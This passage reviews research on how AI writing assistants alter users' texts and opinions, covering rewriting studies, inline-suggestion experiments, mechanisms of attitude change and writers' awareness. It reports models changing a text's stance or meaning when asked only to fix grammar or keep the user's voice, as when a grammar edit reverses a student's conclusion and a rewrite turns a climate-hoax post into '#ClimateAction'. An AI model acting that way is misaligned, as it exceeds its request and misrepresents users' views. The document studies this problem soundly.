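
The editing study avoids the problem that people who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft and revised it after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

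The researchers gave the models five kinds of instruction: revise the essay, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, and expand on its ideas. In a plot of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them farther and mostly in the same direction, into an area that contained no student's essay. The effect was largest when the models completed or expanded an essay, but it also appeared with the two most cautious instructions.

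The exact wording of those instructions matters. The prompt for "minimal" edits told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". It didn't ask for small changes, and the models rewrote the essays. On a measure of vocabulary change that runs from 0 (identical word frequencies) to 1 (no words in common), Claude's versions averaged at least 0.57 with this prompt and 0.48 when it was told simply to revise. The students' own revisions mostly fell between 0.2 and 0.3.

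The grammar prompt asked only for grammar corrections, but in the main analysis the model also received the expert's comments, which could call for better evidence or clearer reasoning. When the researchers repeated the test without the comments, the average shift on one embedding measure fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini. About two thirds of the shift therefore disappeared when the model had only the draft and the request to correct its grammar, as it would when someone asks a chatbot to fix the grammar of an e-mail.

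### A conclusion that changed under a grammar edit

One published example shows how such a shift can change an argument. A student who opposed self-driving cars ended with two grammatically correct sentences. In the first, the student predicted that gradually adding these cars to the roads would cause "lingering tension". In the second, the student reasoned that perhaps America is not ready for them, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons".

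Claude's version, produced under the grammar instruction, changes the meaning in four ways. The tension, which lingers in the original, now lasts "until production costs are reduced", a cause that is not in the original sentences. The reason for the conclusion becomes that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", the opposite of what the student wrote. The word "perhaps" is gone. America is now unready only "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which changes the question from whether to adopt the cars to when.

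The new passage also contradicts itself, because a country would seem to have a reason to go ahead if the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. A careful writer would probably notice this, but the shift from "perhaps not" to "not until" is easier to miss because the claim that America isn't ready remains.

The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem and don't report how many of the 86 essays changed sides. Counting them would require someone to score the position in each text, because the distance between two embeddings doesn't measure whether the position changed.

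### Rewriting posts on contested topics

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 13 topics. It used Twitter posts and single-sentence arguments from the web that people had already labelled as for or against something. The models had to improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts, with standing instructions to keep "the user's voice and meaning". LinkedIn offered a similar feature for improving posts, which it withdrew in 2026 after more than two years.

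For each text, the researchers worded the request three ways and collected five outputs per wording. To score a text, they compared its embedding with the average embeddings of texts for and against the topic, which gave a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They counted scores above 0.5 as in favour. The table shows how often a rewritten text ended up on the opposite side from the original, for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, and for GPT-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the test.

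| Topic | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | GPT: against to for | GPT: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improved posts* | | | | |
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
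| *Posts drafted from arguments* | | | | |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear energy | 27.3% | 0.5% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Marijuana legalization | 26.0% | 1.3% | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| Minimum wage | 10.2% | 1.8% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Most of the changes go in one direction. Gemma moved three in five anti-feminist posts to the other side but almost no feminist ones. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute, where most of the team works, lists gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism among the positions the models favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they disfavoured. GPT-5.6-luna reversed far fewer texts, but still reversed about a fifth of the arguments against gun control. Its few reversals on atheism mostly went in the opposite direction from Gemma's.

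Some reversals are obvious. One post mocked a United Nations warning with the words "SO ALARMING" and the hashtag "#climatechangehoax". A model from the French company Mistral rewrote the post to present thinning Arctic ice as a real cause for alarm and replaced the hashtag with "#ClimateAction".

A user would probably not publish that version, so Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded reversals from their main analysis and measured only shifts within a post's original side. Gemma still moved the average post significantly on every topic. Among the improved posts, the average moved towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Writers are more likely to miss these milder shifts. In one example, a woman remarks ironically that wanting a better world for everyone apparently makes her ugly, and adds "#feminist". In the version by Meta's Llama 3.1, she says she is proud to stand up for equality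 and that this makes her "unapologetically beautiful", which raises the score from 0.70 to 0.97.

### How far the scores measure opinion

A program produced all of these scores, and no human readers checked them. It placed 87% of the original Twitter posts on the correct side overall, and 82% of those on feminism. The researchers used only posts that it had classified correctly. Because the program sometimes misclassifies the new version, a few posts would appear to switch sides even if the rewriting never changed their meaning. But random errors can't explain a split of 61% against 0.4%.

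A systematic error is more worrying. Chatbots tend to make text warmer and more enthusiastic, and an enthusiastic post on a topic such as feminism or Hillary Clinton may resemble supporters' posts whatever it argues. The same tendency could explain the result on atheism, where the "against" posts are largely expressions of faith. One of these posts, a line about Christ and the cross, moved from 0.17 to 0.05 after a model added a sentence of thanks. Both versions express the same religious view, but the second is more effusive.

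Tsirtsis and colleagues checked that the scores respond to political content. When they told the model to adopt a more conservative viewpoint, its tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. The scores therefore probably capture opinion to a large extent, but this check doesn't show how much of the original shift was a change in tone. The wording of the requests may also have contributed to the shift, because one of the three versions asked the model to make the post "more engaging", and the model may have done so by strengthening lukewarm opinions.

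The opinion a model gives when asked for a statement is a poor predictor of the direction of its edits. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was 0.41, and on atheism they pointed in opposite directions.

An instruction that names no side can also bias a model's output. The same team tested a feature on X that uses Grok to explain other people's posts. They used 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. Grok's explanations supported the pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than the pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed a guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", the difference was no longer significant. This feature affects what people read rather than what they write, but a writing assistant could be given a similar guideline.

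### More neutral or more extreme?

The heavy users in the money study produced more neutral essays, whereas many of the rewritten posts became more emphatic. Ratings by human readers support the second pattern. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, 10,017 people rated political paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. When the paragraphs were AI-assisted, they rated the writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and the writers 7.8 points more confident. In a follow-up, adding an instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the effect.

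In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency without human writers. They gave a model one of 112 propositions and a position on a five-point scale, and asked it for a short argument. A second copy of the model then had to identify the position from the argument alone. None of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time in the standard set-up. With GPT-5.4, the second copy correctly identified "agree strongly" in more than 99% of trials but "agree" in only 15%, mostly because it answered "agree strongly" instead. Some of the errors may arise when the second copy reads the argument, since an argument for mild agreement can look much like one for strong agreement.

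These results are compatible if the model's response depends on whether the writer gives it a position. Models tend to state a position more forcefully when they receive a stance or an opinionated draft, and to survey both sides when they receive an open question. Although a participant in the money study asked the chatbot "How does money lead to happiness?", which invites a one-sided answer, it began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning whether people state their view before the model writes anything.

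Rewriting can also change the meaning of a text that doesn't argue for a position. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, found that model revisions use the first person less and state fewer of the narrator's reasons. In the revisions, the narrator seems to have already understood the experience instead of working it out while writing.

### Writers' own attitudes

All of this evidence concerns expressed opinions. The students of 2021 never saw what the models did to their essays, and the people whose posts Tsirtsis and colleagues used took no part in the experiment, so it is unknown whether either group would have accepted the new versions, let alone whether reading them would have changed their minds.

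The results from biased assistants are a poor guide here, because participants saw the suggestions while they were still working out what to say. Someone who asks for a rewrite has already put an opinion into words. Being able to compare the rewrite with the original might protect the writer's attitude, but it might not if the polished version seems like a better statement of the same view. An experiment could ask people for their positions some weeks before they write, randomly assign each draft to be corrected by a human copy-editor or rewritten by an ordinary model, then return the drafts and ask again.

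### Simulating the spread of rewritten posts

Even if writers keep their opinions, their readers see only the altered text. Tsirtsis and colleagues explored the possible consequences with a mathematical model of a social network. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1 and updates it repeatedly:

new opinion = s · starting opinion + (1 − s) · average opinion in the posts they read

The stubbornness s is the weight people give to their initial opinion. In the simplest version, an assistant rewrites every post and moves its opinion part of the way towards a fixed point. Suppose the average opinion is 0.4, the fixed point is 0.7 and each rewrite covers 20% of the distance. One round of rewriting then raises the average opinion in the posts by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.06.

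Readers' opinions move towards these posts, and the posts they write next express the new opinions and go through the assistant again. If everyone has the same stubbornness, s, and people influence one another equally, the final shift is the single-round shift multiplied by (1 − s) / (s + 0.2(1 − s)). With s = 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.6 and the average opinion ends up 0.095 higher. With s = 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.6, so the network dampens the bias instead of amplifying it.

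The team also ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, with shifts estimated from posts Gemma had rewritten. When 60% of users had the model edit everything they posted about abortion, the long-run change in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the single-round shift, the largest result among many combinations of stubbornness and starting opinions. The researchers measured how the model rewrites posts but assumed the rest, including that users publish every rewrite and that readers respond to it as they would to a friend's own words.

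## How suggestions change the process of writing

Finished texts and survey answers show little about what happens while a person is writing. To study this, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States and Britain who had each just written a post about social media with a biased assistant. The researchers replayed the session on screen, pausing when a suggestion appeared or the writer responded to one, and asked what the writer had been thinking and planning at that moment. They also looked for signs of the same behaviour in the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

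In Flower and Hayes's classic psychological model of writing, a writer searches memory for something to say, puts it into words, writes it down and evaluates it. Many of the interviewees started by evaluating a suggestion. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, in which the writer judges and extends suggestions instead of first producing their own ideas. In their account, a suggestion first captures the writer's attention. The writer then includes it if they agree with it, and finally adapts it to their own voice and experience.

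### From "What do I think?" to "Do I agree with this?"

The editor showed a suggestion when the writer stopped typing, and people often stop typing to think. One interviewee, a trained writer, complained that when they paused to compose their next thought, they found a sentence to read instead. They tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. Others found the grey text hard to ignore because it appeared right where they were looking.

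The assistant let the interviewee labelled P4 judge a ready-made argument instead of thinking of one. P4 already thought social media was harmful, and its suggestions supported that view. A complete sentence appeared in about a second, and P4 only had to read it and decide whether to agree, which took less effort than coming up with a reason. P4 accepted suggestions they agreed with, even when they would have chosen different wording. The assistant did not change which side P4 was on, but P4 said in the interview, "I probably would've given a different reason".

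Some interviewees accepted suggestions simply because they didn't disagree with them. P7 kept sentences that "didn't contradict what I was going to say". P1 admired the prose, which seemed to come from someone who had researched the subject, and after about four sentences began pressing Tab without reading to the end. P15 had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". There are true things to say on both sides of most public questions, so a writer who checks each suggestion for truth can still end up with a one-sided post.

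People rejected some suggestions because they had no personal experience of what the text described, and others because the text was too negative, too bland or unlike their own writing.

After accepting a suggestion, many writers made it more personal. One interviewee, P7, had meant to write about people with particular interests, such as hobbies or philosophical debates. P7 instead accepted two general sentences in favour of social media from the assistant, then drew on personal experience to explain how social media connects people. P7 also deleted "overall" from the claim that "overall, social media is good for society" because P7 was unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. This softened the claim, but the post was still organized around it. In most of the edits they described, interviewees changed words, shortened sentences or added examples but kept the main idea.

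Rejected suggestions could also influence what people wrote next. Two interviewees disliked a suggestion enough to write about its topic and argue the opposite side. Bhat and colleagues compare this to how news organizations influence which issues people think about, even when they don't determine people's opinions on them. The pattern also appeared in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (Bhat, 2022), an earlier study in which 14 amateur writers each wrote one review with suggestions and one without. The writers borrowed parts of suggestions they disagreed with as a whole, and some changed how they usually planned.

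The interviews are good evidence of how writing with this assistant felt, but weaker evidence of what caused any particular sentence. The interview guide included the question "Where did you get the idea for this sentence?" and gave the assistant's suggestion as a possible source, which may have encouraged people to credit the assistant. All 19 people wrote with a strongly biased assistant, so there was no comparison group. People also abandon their plans when writing alone, and nobody can tell from these interviews how much more often these writers did so.

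### Accepted text and saved time

In the logs, participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds compared with 269 in the control group. For the median participant, who accepted 28 words of a 112-word post, the saving was about 10%. If writers only had to press Tab, accepting a third of a post should save something like a third of the work.

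Much of the missing time went into longer pauses. Participants paused for about 110 seconds per session while suggestions were on the screen. Bhat and colleagues simulated when suggestions would have appeared for the control group and estimated 72 seconds of comparable pauses. Subtracting these pauses leaves 197 seconds for the control group and about 139 for the participants who saw suggestions. The rest of the work therefore took about 30% less time with suggestions, close to the share of text that came from the assistant, but the longer pauses used up two thirds of that gain.

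Bhat and colleagues attribute the extra pause time to evaluating suggestions. Participants may have spent some of it waiting while the editor revealed its text letter by letter, or accepting a sentence one word at a time. On the other hand, they may also have spent part of the first 72 seconds reading when they would otherwise have been thinking, and the logs do not show which they were doing. The comparison is also less reliable than the original experiment because the researchers removed incomplete logs and sessions with unusual timing. This excluded 17% of the sessions with an assistant and 9% of those without one, so the remaining groups may differ in more than whether they had an assistant.

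### Where shared topics come from

To trace ideas through the logs, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the writing and the suggestions into 20 topics, such as addiction, privacy, and friends and family. The odds that a post covered a topic were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. For example, if 20% of posts covered a topic when the writer had seen no suggestions about it, about 50% would cover it when the writer had seen one or more. Part of this association is automatic, because anyone who accepts a sentence about privacy has a post that mentions privacy. For text that participants typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, equivalent to a rise from 20% to 29%.

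Even the smaller figure does not show that the suggestion gave the writer the idea. The model continues the writer's text, so a person who types "My cousin was bullied online" will probably see a suggestion about bullying, and would probably have written more about bullying anyway.

The observed odds ratio could arise without any influence on writers if the model is slightly more likely to suggest a topic to people who were already going to write about it. Suppose that 100 of 200 writers will write about bullying whatever the assistant suggests, and the other 100 will not. Because the first group's earlier sentences lean towards the subject, the model suggests it to 50 of them, compared with 38 of the others. The odds of writing about bullying are then 50 to 38 among people who saw such a suggestion and 50 to 62 among the rest. The odds ratio is 1.63, almost exactly what Bhat and colleagues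 found for self-written text.

The calculation also combines all 20 topics. Friends and family are an obvious subject for a post about social media, and both assistants suggested them. Popular topics like this tend to appear in both suggestions and posts even if writers ignore every suggestion. The same problem affects the finding that a topic's frequency in the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its frequency in the posts. Bhat and colleagues describe their work as "not strictly causal".

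The random assignment of the favourable and critical assistants provides firmer evidence, because a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from what people had intended to say. Compared with the control group, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, friends and family. The assistants therefore changed the mix of topics. However, these totals include suggested text that people accepted, so they do not measure how much the suggestions influenced what people typed themselves.

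*AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (Poddar, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) analysed self-descriptions by 192 people who were introducing themselves to potential guests on a hospitality website. Each person was randomly assigned an assistant that favoured one of three topics: hobbies, work or hospitality. People with the hobby assistant wrote an average of 19.6 words about their hobbies, compared with 10.2 for those with the hospitality assistant and 7.3 for those with the work assistant. People with the work assistant wrote an average of 14.3 words about work, compared with about 6 in the other groups. The groups differed less in how much they wrote about hospitality, probably because the task already called for it.

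Poddar and colleagues then adjusted for the number of words each person accepted. This reduced the difference in words about hobbies between users of the hobby and work assistants from 12.3 to 9.9. The remaining difference suggests that people took up topics from suggestions they read but did not accept. But participants chose how much to accept, so the adjustment has the same selection problem as the results for writers who accepted nothing. The two researchers who sorted the sentences by topic also knew which assistant each person had used, which could have influenced close decisions.

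Another way to deal with the problem is to use a suggestion that does not depend on the writer's text. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) asked 47 people to read a short story by O. Henry and write two responses to it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. Everyone who had help with a given task saw the same suggestion, so the researchers could also compare it with responses by people who had never seen it. The odds ratios from the logs lack this baseline.

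Responses by people who had not seen the suggestion were already similar to it, with an average cosine similarity of 0.642, because both were about the same story. Among people who had seen it, the average was 0.676, a difference that could have arisen by chance (p = 0.086). The overlap in vocabulary rose from 9.3% to 10.8%. The clearest change was in how often the response and the suggestion matched in positive or negative tone, a score that rose from 0.040 to 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1.

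Most of the influence appeared in an analytical task, where the suggestion was a complete answer. In a creative task, where the suggestion was an outline, only the match in tone increased significantly. Since the kind of task and the kind of suggestion changed together, either could explain the difference. The suggestions also weren't inline; inline suggestions interrupt a person mid-sentence and might have a stronger effect. Still, Welzel and Vincent's results are a reason not to treat every resemblance between a suggestion and a text as influence.

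An experiment on inline suggestions could generate a suggestion every time the writer pauses but display only a random half of them. Researchers could then compare what people typed next with both the displayed and the withheld suggestions. The effect of seeing suggestions would be how much more closely the text resembled the displayed ones than the withheld ones.

### Explanations of the change in attitude

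Reactive writing helps to explain how an argument gets into a post, but not why the writer's survey answer changes. Suppose a woman who is undecided about social media accepts the suggestion "It leaves many teenagers lonelier" and adds a story about her nephew. Afterwards she answers that social media is not good for society. Psychologists could explain this in at least five ways:

| Explanation | Why her answer changed | What should make the change larger |
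|---|---|---|
| New information | She learned of a harm she had not considered | Convincing arguments that are new to her |
| Social pressure | She went along with the assistant as she might with a person | An assistant that seems human or seems to expect agreement |
| Self-perception | She looked at what she had written and concluded that she must be a critic | A vague opinion beforehand, and a free choice of what to write |
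| Cognitive dissonance | Her critical post conflicted with her undecided view, which was uncomfortable, so she changed the view | A sharper conflict, and a free choice of what to write |
| Biased scanning | She had been thinking about harms, so harms came to mind first | More thought about one side shortly before the question |

Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 experiments, named the last three as possible explanations in an interview with Dolan, but said the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. More than one may well be involved.

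**New information** is probably not the whole explanation, because the static list had a weaker effect than the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues add that arguments should persuade people gradually, as they have in studies of people writing together, but the opinions in the 2023 posts already differed in the first sentence.

That second point is weaker evidence than it seems. The assistant offered text at the writer's first pause, so accepted words could change the opinion expressed in the opening sentence before the writer's own opinion had changed. The sentence ratings also measure the opinion in the post, and the researchers asked about the writers' attitudes only once, at the end. To find out whether attitudes shift gradually, they would have to stop some participants after one sentence and others after three or five, and compare their attitudes.

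Information seems to matter in conversations with chatbots. In one study in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the amount people said they had learned had a correlation of 0.85 with the change in their attitudes. The reported p-values suggest that this correlation rests on only about eight data points, so it probably compares the averages of different conditions rather than individual people. Models prompted to use information also changed attitudes more than models with other prompts. But a chatbot can present facts over a whole conversation, while an inline suggestion has room for only a sentence or two. P15 described the suggested harms of social media as things "we know are real issues", so the suggestions reminded at least this writer of harms they already knew about.

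There is little evidence for social pressure as an explanation. Jakesch and colleagues presented the assistant as a tool, and participants' comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to comply with it. Most participants did consider the assistant knowledgeable. Even among those whose views it contradicted, only 15% said that it lacked knowledge or expertise. But people who accept a claim because they think its source is knowledgeable are responding more to information than to a desire for approval.

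**Self-perception and cognitive dissonance.** According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people with no clear sense of their own attitude infer it from their behaviour, as an onlooker would. This could explain why the assistant had more effect than the list, if people who used the assistant wrote more one-sided essays and then inferred their opinions from them. The theory also fits the larger shift that Ashkinaze and colleagues found on the topic where opinions were probably less settled. It fits less well with the shifts that Folhapress reported among people with extreme views, although chance variation in the answers may partly explain those.

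Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding two inconsistent thoughts, such as "I support this" and "I have just argued against it". It seems less suited to explaining reactive writing, because people who accept only suggestions they agree with feel little conflict. One interviewee, P2, noticed moving away from a neutral position and reported being "fine with it". Writers may still feel some conflict when they agree with each sentence but not with the overall impression.

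The classic test of cognitive dissonance is to have people write an essay against their own view. Some are reminded that they are free to refuse, while others are told to write. Those in the second group can blame the instruction, so they should feel less discomfort and change their attitudes less. In Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment, the difference was very large (d = 2.40), but each group had only ten people.

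Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the test with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). Emphasizing free choice made no significant difference to attitudes, but people who had argued against their own view had significantly different attitudes from people who had written a neutral essay. Sleegers said the second result tends to support the theory's core hypothesis (Association for Psychological Science, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*). It supports the other explanations about as well, because people who wrote the neutral essay had not spent the time thinking of arguments for the opposing side.

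The lack of an effect of choice is also hard to explain with self-perception theory. People who are told to write an essay have little reason to treat it as a sign of their own opinion, so this theory also predicts that their attitudes will change less than those of people who had a choice. Both theories could still be right if the people who were told to write felt about as free as the others. Otherwise, the result suggests that arguing for a position can change attitudes for a reason unrelated to choice.

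Greenwald (1975) argued in *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* that it is hard to design a survey experiment that separates the two theories. Researchers had tried reminding people of their original attitude. They expected the reminder to increase attitude change under dissonance theory, because the conflict becomes more obvious, and to reduce it under self-perception theory, because people no longer need to infer what they think. One experiment favoured self-perception and another favoured dissonance.

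Greenwald pointed out that each theory could just as easily have made the opposite prediction. Dissonance theory can also predict a smaller shift, because a vivid original attitude may resist change. Self-perception theory can predict a larger one, because behaviour that contradicts a well-known attitude can seem especially revealing. If a priest known for opposing abortion joins a march in favour of it, onlookers may conclude that the priest now strongly supports it. Asking writers for their opinion before they see any suggestions therefore provides a useful baseline, but it could not settle which theory is right. Greenwald thought physical signs of discomfort might be more informative.

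The people who accepted no suggestions offer a better test of self-perception and dissonance against the other theories. Both require the writer to have argued for something, whether by typing the words or pressing Tab. If these people's essays were no more one-sided than they would have been without the assistant, but their attitudes still shifted, neither theory could explain the shift. New information and biased scanning could, because both require only that people read the suggestions. The news reports of the 2026 experiments describe these people's attitudes but not the opinions in their essays.

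**Biased scanning.** When people answer a question about their attitude, they consider the arguments that come to mind, and someone who has just spent five minutes on the harms of social media will find harms easier to recall. P1 described something like this, saying that the suggestions turned their thoughts towards the disadvantages and that they "started thinking less about the pros". The explanation does not depend on free choice, so it is compatible with the result from the 39 laboratories. It can also explain why the list had a weaker effect, since participants had seen it less recently when they took the survey.

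Biased scanning fits the existing results best, partly because it rules out few possible results. One prediction it makes that could fail is that interviewees who argued against a suggestion should have moved away from the assistant's position, or at least not towards it, because they spent their time thinking of reasons on the other side. The topic counts in the logs can't test this, because they don't distinguish arguments against a suggestion from arguments that build on it.

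A more direct test would be to ask a random half of the participants, both those who used the assistant and those who didn't, to list two arguments for each side just before the survey. If the assistant had only made one side easier to recall, listing the arguments should remove most of the difference in opinion between its users and the control group. Much of the difference should remain if people had learned something new or had come to see themselves as critics of social media.

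## What writers notice about the influence

A person who writes a post with a biased assistant may not notice that the suggestions favour one side, that they have changed the post's argument, or that they have changed the person's own opinion. Someone can notice one of these and miss the others. In the interviews by Bhat and colleagues, participant P5 saw that the suggestions were all positive about social media and called the assistant "skewed in its agenda", but still spent part of the post arguing against points it had raised. P2 realised that the post had drifted from a neutral position but felt no pressure from the assistant. P1 noticed a change of opinion and said that a suggestion had "kinda convinced me that the cons are more".

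Researchers can read suggestions to see whether they were one-sided. Establishing whether the suggestions changed a particular person's post or opinion is much harder, because nobody knows what that person would have written or thought without them.

### Answers in the surveys

After the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants who had used an assistant whether its suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of participants whose views matched the suggestions noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those whose views differed from them. More than half of the second group still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. In the 2026 experiments, roughly three quarters of participants with an assistant said the same of theirs, according to Science News.

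Most of these people were wrong about the balance, since the suggestions mostly argued for one side. But the question combined balance with reasonableness, so a person who noticed the slant could still agree with the statement because each suggestion seemed reasonable. Others read only two or three suggestions and had little basis for judging. The 10% and 30% may therefore understate how many people noticed a slant.

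Jakesch and colleagues also asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". About 34% of participants who agreed with the assistant said yes, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to notice the assistant's slant but less likely to say it had influenced them. One likely reason is that they accepted less of its text and judged its influence by how much they had accepted. Dolan reports that in 2026, most participants rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments.

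A "yes" to this question is also ambiguous. It could mean that the assistant supplied a good example for the post, or that the writer's opinion changed.

### When a denial of influence is correct

The experiments found a shift in the average of a group, which can happen even when most of its members don't change. The result therefore doesn't show that a particular person who denies being influenced is mistaken.

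An average shift in opinion doesn't show how many writers are wrong when they deny being influenced. Suppose 100 people write with an assistant, and their average answer on a five-point scale ends up half a point closer to the assistant's position than it would otherwise have been. That shift could come from 25 people moving two points and 75 not moving at all. If those 75 say the assistant did not change their opinion, all of them are right. The same shift could also come from 50 people moving one point each and 50 not moving. If 75 people still deny any change, at least 25 of them are wrong.

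The 2023 survey is similarly inconclusive. With the favourable assistant, the share of people who said social media is good for society was 10 percentage points higher than in the control group, and the share who said it is not was 8 points lower. As few as 10 people in every 100 could produce this difference by switching to "good", eight from "not good" and two from undecided, and a larger share than that acknowledged influence.

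The true number of people whose views shifted was probably higher, because some may have shifted too little to change their answer, and a few may have shifted in the opposite direction. The question about influence also covered the argument in the post, where the average effect was larger, and about three quarters of participants had accepted at least some suggested text. Still, the survey doesn't show that most of the denials were false.

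The four-topic experiment of 2026 allows a better check, because the researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand. If the people who denied any influence moved further towards the assistant's side than the control group did, some of their denials were probably wrong. The comparison would be imperfect, since people who deny influence may differ from the control group in other ways.

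### The feeling of control

Most of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control of what they wrote. P14 said they would not accept anything they disagreed with, and P2 said they could always change the text later. P7 denied being influenced, explaining that "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions".

These writers controlled every sentence in their posts, but not which ideas the assistant showed them. Suppose a writer sees six suggestions about the harms of social media, rejects four and accepts two. She has used her judgement six times, but her post contains two harms and perhaps none of the benefits she might otherwise have thought of. A writer can reject some suggestions and still be steered by the rest, which P7's reasoning doesn't allow for. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the feeling of control may have concealed the influence, and may explain why people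 were comfortable accepting text from an opinionated assistant.

The interviewees were probably more aware of the suggestions' influence than ordinary users are, because they had just watched a replay of their session that highlighted the suggestions they had accepted. Ordinary users don't see such a replay after writing an e-mail. After watching the replay, P15 acknowledged that the suggestions had been "geared towards fake news, mental health, harassment".

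Writers may notice a change in their style more easily than a change in their opinions. The heavy users in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues recognised that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice. However, many of them had let a chatbot write long passages, which are harder to overlook than a few accepted phrases.

### Recollections of an earlier opinion

At the end of their study, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what their opinions had been earlier. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions nearly the same on average, but the opinions they recalled differed by treatment by 14% of a standard deviation. This suggests that some participants misremembered, so researchers can't measure influence simply by asking people afterwards what they used to think.

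The assistants moved current attitudes by about 20% of a standard deviation relative to the control group. If the 14% is also a difference from the control group, recollections moved about two thirds as far as current attitudes. If it is the difference between the two assistant groups, whose current attitudes were about 41% of a standard deviation apart, recollections moved about a third as far.

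A researcher who relies on writers' memories of their earlier opinions will underestimate the influence if writers remember those opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. For example, if a man's opinion rises from 0 to 1 while he writes, but he later remembers starting at 0.7, the researcher will calculate a change of 0.3 instead of 1.

The same problem affects questions about what a writer had wanted to say. His memory of his earlier opinion has already shifted towards the suggestion, so he will probably report a closer match between the two than there was. This can happen even without a false memory, if he wants his answer about the past to agree with the one he has just given about the present. In either case, his answer is poor evidence of what he thought beforehand.

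### Forgetting whose idea it was

People also lose track of where their ideas came from. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to think of solutions to practical problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Participants noted each idea in a few keywords and later wrote a sentence about it. They used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later they saw the sentences again, without the keywords, and said whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with AI. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers.

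| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People were worst at identifying the source of an idea when the chatbot had supplied it and they had written the sentence themselves. This combination most resembles reactive writing, in which a writer develops a suggested point in their own words. People answered correctly 37.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own more often than not. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100, compared with 85 for work done entirely without AI, and it was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

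The way people made their guesses probably partly explains the result. In a closing question, 58% said that writing style could help them recognise the source. If a sentence was in their own style, they may have assumed that the idea was theirs too.

Some of the claims may also have been partly true. When participants used the chatbot, they could only paste in its text, so a person who had already thought of banning plastic bags had to get the chatbot to write that idea. The experiment used a chatbot in a side panel and problems that were not controversial. It did not test inline suggestions, which blend more closely into the writer's text and might be even harder to trace a week later.

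### Warnings and debriefings

Telling participants that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in the four-topic experiment of 2026, whether the researchers warned them before they wrote or debriefed them immediately afterwards, Dolan reports. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, had expected the warning to work, partly because similar measures have had some success against misinformation.

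Accounts of the warning differ. Dolan describes it as an explicit notice that the assistant was biased. Scientific American describes it as a caution about possible misinformation, but also quotes Mor Naaman as saying that the team told people the AI would be biased. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The wording matters because a person who expects errors will check whether each suggestion is true, and one-sided suggestions can pass that check. P15 accepted them because they "weren't wrong". A person who knows that the assistant is biased against the death penalty could instead look for the arguments it leaves out.

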